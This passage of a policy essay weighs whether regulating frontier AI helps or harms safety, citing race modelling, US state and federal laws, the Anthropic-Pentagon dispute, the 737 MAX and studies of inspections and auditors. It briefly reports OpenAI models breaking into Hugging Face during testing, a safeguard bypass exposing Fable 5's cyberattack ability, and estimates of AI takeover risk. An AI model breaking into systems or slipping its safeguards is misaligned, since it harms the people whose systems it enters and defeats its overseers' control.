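But Gan also found that some rules backfire. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe when only the leader follows a rule. The first column of figures applies if the danger ends once either country completes the most powerful AI, for example because the winner can then stop the other's project. The second applies if the other project continues.

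| Rule on the leader | Danger ends with the first to finish | Other project continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of computing for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% for research on stronger models, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Twelve-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |

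The limit on risk and the restriction to older models both make the leader's own project safer, but they slow it most near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then gets close, though it never overtakes the leader, and the world has two very dangerous projects instead of one. A requirement to move computing from customers to safety research avoids this problem because it doesn't slow the leader.

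AI Futures Project recommends the opposite, with most of the delay coming late, when the risk of going too fast is highest and AI can help most with safety research. In an example with invented numbers, it supposes that a limit on risk reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The disagreement depends on how much danger a rival adds by getting close at that late stage.

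Gan took the 75 percent figure and the length of the lead from AI Futures Project. Both are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, so the results are better evidence about which kinds of rules could backfire than about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Are Chinese developers unbound and careless?

Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public has generally had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. American law imposes no comparable check before release. However, the Chinese assessment is largely about content, including political content, so a company can comply and still know little about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 rules also don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China.

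Foreign companies may also have to follow the rules of the places where they sell. The EU AI Act covers developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based, so a Chinese company selling there has the same duties as an American one. The law is harder to enforce against a company that publishes a model's weights and has no staff or assets in Europe, because nobody can recall the copies.

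It is not clear that Chinese developers are less careful. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of increasingly capable AI. OpenAI's models, meanwhile, broke into Hugging Face. The clearest difference is how companies release their models. Users can modify an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, however carefully the developer trained it.

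The risk of this kind of misuse depends more on the weakest safeguards than on which developer leads. Slowing the leading American developers would not make a poorly protected model dangerous any sooner, and it would delay the danger if their rivals learn from them. The argument that regulation hands the lead to less careful developers is stronger for loss of control or military advantage, where being first might be decisive.

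### Open developers and outside scrutiny

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard states the version about smaller developers most fully in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to proposals to license the development of frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this for a computer, and that a law demanding such a guarantee would force companies to keep their models private and offer the public only a restricted service.

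Howard expected this to concentrate power in the few organisations with full access. He thought others would try to steal the models, bribe their way in or train their own, while most of the experts who could find flaws and develop defences would lack access. He preferred regulating risky uses, holding people liable for misuse and requiring companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

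The argument applies much more to licensing than to the laws that followed. California, New York and the EU do not require a licence to develop a frontier model, and their thresholds exempt most small developers. Open models have also survived. In 2023 Howard judged the best of them less capable than GPT-4, and three years later Kimi K3 was close to the frontier. But Howard's fear that large companies would use safety rules against open competitors is reasonable. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which also undercut the two companies' prices.

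Howard's comparison with open-source software is weaker. When someone finds a flaw in a web server and publishes a fix, most users will want to install it, but anyone who wants a model to help with an attack will keep the flawed version. Outsiders can also examine a model that the public can't download, as evaluators do under the EU Code, although far fewer people take part and the company has more control over who they are.

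He also wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But testing a model is a way of using it, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that testing can do harm. A law that regulated only uses would therefore still have to cover testing inside the laboratory.

The two versions of the displacement argument are in tension. The strongest open models are now mostly Chinese, so a rule that helped these models catch up would be dangerous under the first version but possibly beneficial under the second.

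### Do state laws pull safety teams in different directions?

Critics also say that American states slow developers down by making them satisfy many authorities. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece by the law lecturer Oliver Roberts, counted more than 781 AI bills in state legislatures and warned of up to 50 different safety standards. He was mainly concerned about cost and competition with China, but complying with so many standards could also harm safety if it takes up safety experts' time.

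The number of bills is a poor measure of how regulation affects a frontier developer's safety team. Most bills never become law, and many have nothing to do with frontier AI. Roberts himself observes that California's 18 new AI laws that year were mostly about particular uses. The effect on the safety team depends on whether the few laws on catastrophic risk conflict, add to one another or repeat one another.

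Two laws conflict if a company cannot obey both, for example if one state requires it to publish a test result that another requires it to keep secret. The main duties in California and New York do not appear to conflict. Both states require companies to publish a safety framework, and a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's too, though California's is shorter when lives are in imminent danger. Illinois also requires an audit, which adds work but doesn't prevent a company from obeying the other two laws.

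Much of the remaining compliance work is repetition. The safety team has to run a test and describe the result only once, and lawyers can do most of the adapting for each authority. Even OpenAI, which had complained of a patchwork, wrote in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) of an "emerging consensus" in state laws.

Differing definitions are a more serious difficulty. CSIS finds that states and countries still disagree about key terms and about what their laws should cover. During an incident, a company might have to check the event against each authority's definition, and the engineers who understand the event may be the only people who can do so. States could avoid this by adopting a common definition and accepting the same report. A single federal law could do the same, though it might limit what states can require.

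## What if the overseer is weak or wants fewer safeguards?

A single federal law would spare developers from dealing with different rules in each state, but safety would then depend more heavily on one government. That government might be too weak to check anything, in which case its approval would reassure people without good reason. Or it might use its power to make companies less careful. The remedies for these problems conflict, because a weak overseer needs more authority, but that authority is dangerous if the overseer wants fewer safeguards.

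### When approval reassures people too much

A weak official check is dangerous because it can create a false sense of security, as Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047. Suppose a group of hospitals catches half of the dangerous flaws in AI models with its own tests, and an official evaluation independently catches a fifth. Together they catch 60 percent. If the hospitals trust the official approval and stop testing, the evaluation alone catches only 20 percent, fewer than the hospitals caught on their own. The official check would do net harm if the hospitals' own rate fell below 37.5 percent.

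Regulatory capture is one reason official oversight may be weak. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that capture can happen without corruption. In a technical field, the company usually knows far more than the regulator, and officials who meet its staff every week find it hard not to defer to them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certifies aircraft designs in the United States, but it has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. These employees act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturers pay them.

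In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail and let it operate at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the low-speed change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

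In October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered Boeing's software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond. That December the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

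A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. The FAA was therefore both deceived and too deferential, and airlines and foreign regulators relied on its approval.

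It is harder to show that the aircraft would have been safer without the FAA. Boeing did have a reason to play down MCAS, because the FAA might otherwise have required expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that happened. But airlines wanted to avoid the cost of training whatever the rules were, and without a regulator nobody could have required it. The FAA also grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash, although it acted later than most other regulators. Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, including a say in who they are, but did not end delegation.

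### A federal tester that cannot say no

OpenAI's June 2026 plan would give a similar role to CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through the plan clause by clause. The tests would become mandatory once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. A developer could still release a model against CAISI's advice, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. This would reduce the risk of false assurance, since customers could see that the government had objected.

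The deadline is a bigger weakness. If CAISI did not finish a test in time, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The check would therefore weaken as CAISI's workload grew. If it could test ten models a year and developers submitted fifteen, five could reach the public without a finished evaluation, and customers might still assume that those models had passed. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. At the least, the developer should have to state that the test was incomplete.

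CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it tests. Some collaboration is unavoidable because the companies employ most of the experts, but a developer that helps define a dangerous ability has an incentive to prefer a definition its own models don't meet. Khan recommends that CAISI keep the final say over its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them.

Under the same plan, each large developer would hire and pay an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed the law and its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit easily. Private auditors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to inspect. Khan argues that with roughly five frontier developers, government inspectors might be quicker to set up and more independent than private auditors.

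### What an audit would have to prove

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also worry about companies "grading their own homework", but they want a network of private auditors. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. The auditor would check the company's claims and also compare its conduct with the law and the industry's best practice, so that a company would find it harder to pass an audit by promising little.

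The proposal's four assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third level nor the fourth is feasible yet. An AI audit today could therefore fail as the FAA did, because the company withheld the decisive test result. If the auditor states the level, readers at least know how much the audit could have missed.

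Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as a board created after the Enron scandal oversees the auditors of American public companies. Audit findings would expire when a model changed in a way that undermined them.

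Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit, but they do not settle who should pay instead. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that who pays matters. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that test or audit AI and would gain from demand for audits, although this work has also shown them how little access outsiders usually get.

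### The case against a central regulator

Ball, one of that paper's many contributors, thinks a single government regulator is the wrong body for frontier AI, partly because developers could capture it. He also objects that a central regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who may all lose business to AI, one place to lobby for restrictions. He cites a Nevada bill on AI systems as an example when discussing rules that would make licensed professionals review AI's work. Such rules could slow the spread of AI without making it more dangerous, so this part of his case is mostly about innovation.

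His practical objections concern safety more directly. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and an overseer of AI will probably need AI to do its job. Congress may fail to pay for the work even when both parties support it. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had bipartisan backing, but Ball reports that it lacks funds and relies on outdated computer systems. Companies may also share less with an agency that could punish them.

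Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might make the certifiers faster and more expert, but it also gives them a reason to please the companies that choose them, as one MP suspected of the boiler insurer at Redcar. His proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. They would have to be strong, because even a lenient certifier's approval would protect a developer from lawsuits.

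### The Pentagon demands fewer restrictions

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government had ample power and wanted the company to drop safeguards. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history of the dispute.

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that the people who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon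 used Claude or stop that use.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon might instead use a different law to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

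Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She found no evidence that Anthropic could access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

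Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals judges found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply an altered version. They did not need to find that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

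On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain despite the ruling in California.

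### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that elected authorities, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor of essential technology should not keep control over lawful military uses. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, observed that even a ban on targeting civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer can hardly plan around a tool the company may withhold for its own reasons.

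This is a good reason to choose another supplier, as Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not justify making contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Two of the appeals judges also worried at the hearing that Claude was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

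Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, agrees with the government that a company's terms of service should not set the limits on AI in war. She wants Congress to set them. Until it does, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" permits anything older laws do not forbid. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon and said it had secured the limits Anthropic wanted, but Duffy notes that OpenAI's only remedy for a violation is to end the contract.

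The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. Wiblin (2026) replied that people can let a fire chief close streets for safety without letting the chief demand bribes to reopen them. Still, critics of oversight can reasonably worry that if every new model needed government approval, an administration could withhold it until a developer dropped a restriction the administration disliked.

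Anthropic did not drop its two restrictions, so its safety practice did not weaken. The larger risk is that other companies will give in sooner after seeing the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. However, the Pentagon's powers came from procurement laws from 2010 and 2018, which Congress wrote without an AI regulator in mind, so rejecting new safety laws would not have removed them.

### Fable and Mythos go offline

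In June 2026 the government intervened against Anthropic again, this time to demand more caution. Amazon had told officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which could expose the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and the related Mythos model. It imposed strict export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline.

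The administration also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6 that same month. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the two actions as a de facto licensing scheme. A White House order issued only weeks earlier had relied on voluntary checks before release.

If the weakness was as serious as Amazon thought, taking the models down quickly may have prevented attacks. But there were no public rules on what evidence would justify a shutdown, who would decide, or what Anthropic had to do to restore access. Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, who was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it. A less well-connected company with the same evidence might not have persuaded officials to act. Developers who expect sudden orders may also become reluctant to report flaws to officials, although nobody has shown this has happened.

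Axios quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who prefers regular assessments of each company's most capable models to relying on a check just before release. That check may be rushed because companies are by then under heavy pressure to launch. Regular assessments would also cover models used only internally. A similar schedule, with published grounds for stopping a model, would have given officials more options than a 90-minute ultimatum. In the same month, Amodei had proposed giving the government power to block a release, but through a defined testing process.

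### How a national minimum becomes a maximum

Congress could also reduce safeguards through federal preemption, by setting minimum standards and barring states from requiring more.

In an invented example, states A, B and C require safety levels of 6, 5 and 0 on a ten-point scale. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to meet the strictest rule.

| Federal law | State A | State B | State C | Level a nationwide developer must meet |
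|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Minimum of 4, stricter state laws survive | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Minimum of 4, states cannot require more | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum of 7, states cannot require more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Minimum of 7 not yet working, state laws already barred | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes Khan's main worry about OpenAI's plan. Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop its tests. Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by keeping state laws in force until the federal system works. Even with a gap, safety practices would weaken only at companies that had been taking precautions because a state required them.

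Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws by the end of November 2026. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. In February 2026 the White House also told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

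The House bill closest to passage has moved away from capping what states can require. A draft in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws survive. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes, and she may go ahead without him when Democrats control both chambers in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

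Senate negotiators took a different approach in September. Their draft bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A demanding federal standard could raise safety if officials enforced it, as in the fourth row of the table. But states could not step in if a later administration stopped enforcing it. Leaving stricter state laws in place protects against that, but creates more duplicated work for developers.

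### Limits on the overseer

A weak overseer needs money, expert staff and access to evidence the company did not select. An independent body should choose the auditor, and the law should punish a company that withholds a relevant test result. Narrow powers and court appeals do little about a regulator that approves whatever companies submit, unless people outside the company can also challenge an approval.

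If the overseer wants fewer safeguards, the wording of its powers matters more. A statute could let an agency delay a model on listed safety grounds but forbid it from making approval depend on removing a precaution. The military could still buy from another supplier, but Congress could specify that a supplier's openly stated restrictions do not make it a supply-chain risk. Henderson already reads the law this way.

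Courts can enforce such limits, but slowly. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation, reasoning that the harm to one company was mostly financial and that the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law in that case normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth bypassed this by declaring the matter urgent. An emergency exception like this can remove the protection just when a company needs it.

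Emergency orders could instead expire after, say, two weeks unless the government gave written reasons and the company had a hearing. Officials could still have stopped Fable within hours in June. Independent technical evidence would help a court judge the government's reasons. The Pentagon justified the designation that Lin struck down with only a four-page memorandum, in which it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Before Hegseth acted, an auditor with access to the installed system could have checked whether Anthropic was able to do that.

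## What measured effects of regulation show

In industries with hundreds of similar workplaces, researchers have measured whether companies take less care once an outsider checks them. The best studies cover workplace injuries, factory pollution and car crashes. None is about AI, and most measure small, frequent harms.

### Inspection and injuries

Inspectors tend to go where people have already been hurt, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous in a simple comparison with uninspected ones, even if inspection helps. Inspection can also look more effective than it is, because a factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year, with or without a visit. According to AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), estimates can be highly inaccurate even after the usual statistical corrections.

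California's safety agency picked some workplaces in high-injury industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by just over 9 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or company survival.

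On these figures, the average cost of an injury claim fell by about 18 percent. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the drop in claims, that inspected employers discouraged workers from making them. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so hiding them would have raised the average cost of the remaining claims.

The US Department of Labor rated the evidence only "moderate" in a review with the same title as the study. The researchers did not have the inspection agency's list of workplaces that were eligible but not selected, so they compared inspected workplaces with uninspected firms in the same industries and regions. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on the random list. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

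This study is better evidence on the Victorian argument about responsibility than anything the Victorians had. If a visit had led employers to treat safety as the inspector's job, injuries should have risen. However, the Californian inspectors could fine employers for what they found and did not certify workplaces as safe, so an owner could not easily use a visit as an excuse. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of official approval, which a company can show to customers or a court.

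Evidence from workplace inspections also casts doubt on the view of Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang that companies already have enough reason to be careful. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, many employers had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves, even though ordinary injuries cost them money every year.

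Enforcement can also change the conduct of companies that no inspector has visited. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release for each fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the larger fine. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violation. IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* puts the sample at 150,000 inspections.

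After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The trade magazine JLC puts the improvement at 73 percent. Employers seem to have acted mainly because they feared costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association says the effect may be weaker now because unions have lost power and many local news outlets are struggling.

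The Californian inspections and OSHA's fines both enforce rules before any harm occurs. Anthropic opposed this kind of enforcement for AI in 2024 because nobody yet knew what good practice was. That objection hardly applies to guards on factory machines, so these studies can't show whether it holds for AI.

### Companies that police themselves

The claim that oversight lowers safety assumes that companies would have done well without it. The American chemical industry tested that assumption on a large scale. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

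Responsible Care resembled the safety frameworks of AI developers. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. Chief executives signed a yearly report on their company's progress, but no outsider had to verify it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

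King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using emissions reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

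Companies that joined the programme were dirtier for their line of business than those that stayed out. In one analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, that gap was no longer statistically significant. This stricter analysis depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might miss a real effect. Neither analysis suggests that the programme helped, and together they provide only weak evidence that it did harm.

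The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, possibly because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme, while members continued at the same pace. King and Lenox warn that a voluntary standard can act as a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies look alike once both have signed it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

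This comparison was possible only because the law required every facility to report its emissions. The association later tightened the programme, and by 2002 it had replaced the codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and check compliance impartially.

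The effect of regulation also depends on the kind of pressure regulators apply. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

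The result about threats is the closest evidence for crowding out among companies, since the day-care experiments in Haifa were about parents. But Short and Toffel did not assign threats at random. A company that makes a promise only under threat was probably reluctant from the start, and that reluctance could explain why it later breaks the promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

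Short and Toffel's results suggest that California, in enforcing SB 53, should put more effort into checking whether companies keep their commitments. The results also suggest trusting a framework less if the company wrote it only because a law required it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their frameworks before any law required them.

### Who pays the auditor

More surveillance helps only if the people who do it report what they find. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

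In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how plants were audited at a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 473 plants. For two years, they assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor. An independent technical team repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, but in the second year their pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half then earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

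Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7 percent of plants over the limit for airborne particles when the true share was 59 percent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

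Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system about six months after the last audit, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, and they had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously good result. Many plants were well over the limit, and the clustering just below it appeared only in the audits. Anyone who relied on those audits would have wrongly concluded that the plants treated the legal minimum as a target. A researcher who looks for the same pattern among AI developers will need measurements that the developers did not supply.

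The experiment changed every part of the system at once, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, a plant could still bribe an auditor assigned by someone else, but repeat measurements make taking the bribe riskier for the auditor. A government that changed only who pays might therefore get much less than the full effect. Under both the old and new systems, about three in ten plants filed no audit each year.

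The same researchers tested extra government inspections in Gujarat over the same period. The group for extra inspections had 481 plants and the comparison group had 479 (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The researchers had the extra visits assigned at random, so the regulator could not choose which plants received them. The treatment raised inspections from about two to four a year per plant (3ie, 2019), but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance improved only slightly.

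The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

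Random inspections did reduce injuries in California. The results in Gujarat may have differed because the regulator there used its penalties in a way that left a plant slightly over its limit with little to fear from a visit. The two Gujarat experiments suggest that a regulator can gain more from reliable information than from twice as many visits.

### Do safety rules encourage risk?

Even a rule that works as intended may lead people to take new risks because they feel safer. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and the classic study of it is Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*. In the 1960s the United States required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, and several other features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman argued that people drove less carefully once a crash was less likely to hurt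 them.

To test this, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared that with the actual number. He recalls in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that he found no benefit. He estimated that more deaths outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it, according to Robertson's summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977).

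Drivers have to become much more reckless to cancel the benefit of a safer car. Suppose a device cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent. If only occupants die in crashes, crashes must rise by 25 percent to bring deaths back to their old level, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If pedestrians, whom the device does not protect, make up a fifth of the deaths, a rise of 19 percent is enough. A rule therefore takes less offsetting behaviour to backfire when more of the victims are outsiders, as almost all of them would be for the gravest dangers from AI.

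Later work mostly disagreed with Peltzman about the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but thought the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found no sign that belted drivers became more dangerous to others.

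However, most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, according to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, but they used totals for large areas, which are weak evidence about behaviour. For example, if 50,000 people were forecast to die without a law and 50,000 died with it, the law seems useless. But if the forecast was 10 percent too low, the law saved 5,000 lives.

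Even Peltzman's original result was that the rules had no overall effect on safety, although they made pedestrians less safe. Offsetting behaviour is also no reason to prefer self-regulation, because a developer with better safeguards may feel able to release a more capable model whether a law required the safeguards or the company chose them. Such behaviour counts against outside oversight in particular only if official approval makes developers more confident than their own tests would.

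Peltzman had made a stronger charge against drug regulation in 1973. A 1962 law required the Food and Drug Administration to approve claims that a new drug worked before anyone could sell it. As Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains, Peltzman argued that the cost of delaying new drugs far exceeded the law's benefit. If he was right, the law led to deaths by keeping useful drugs from patients, but it did not make the drugs on sale more dangerous.

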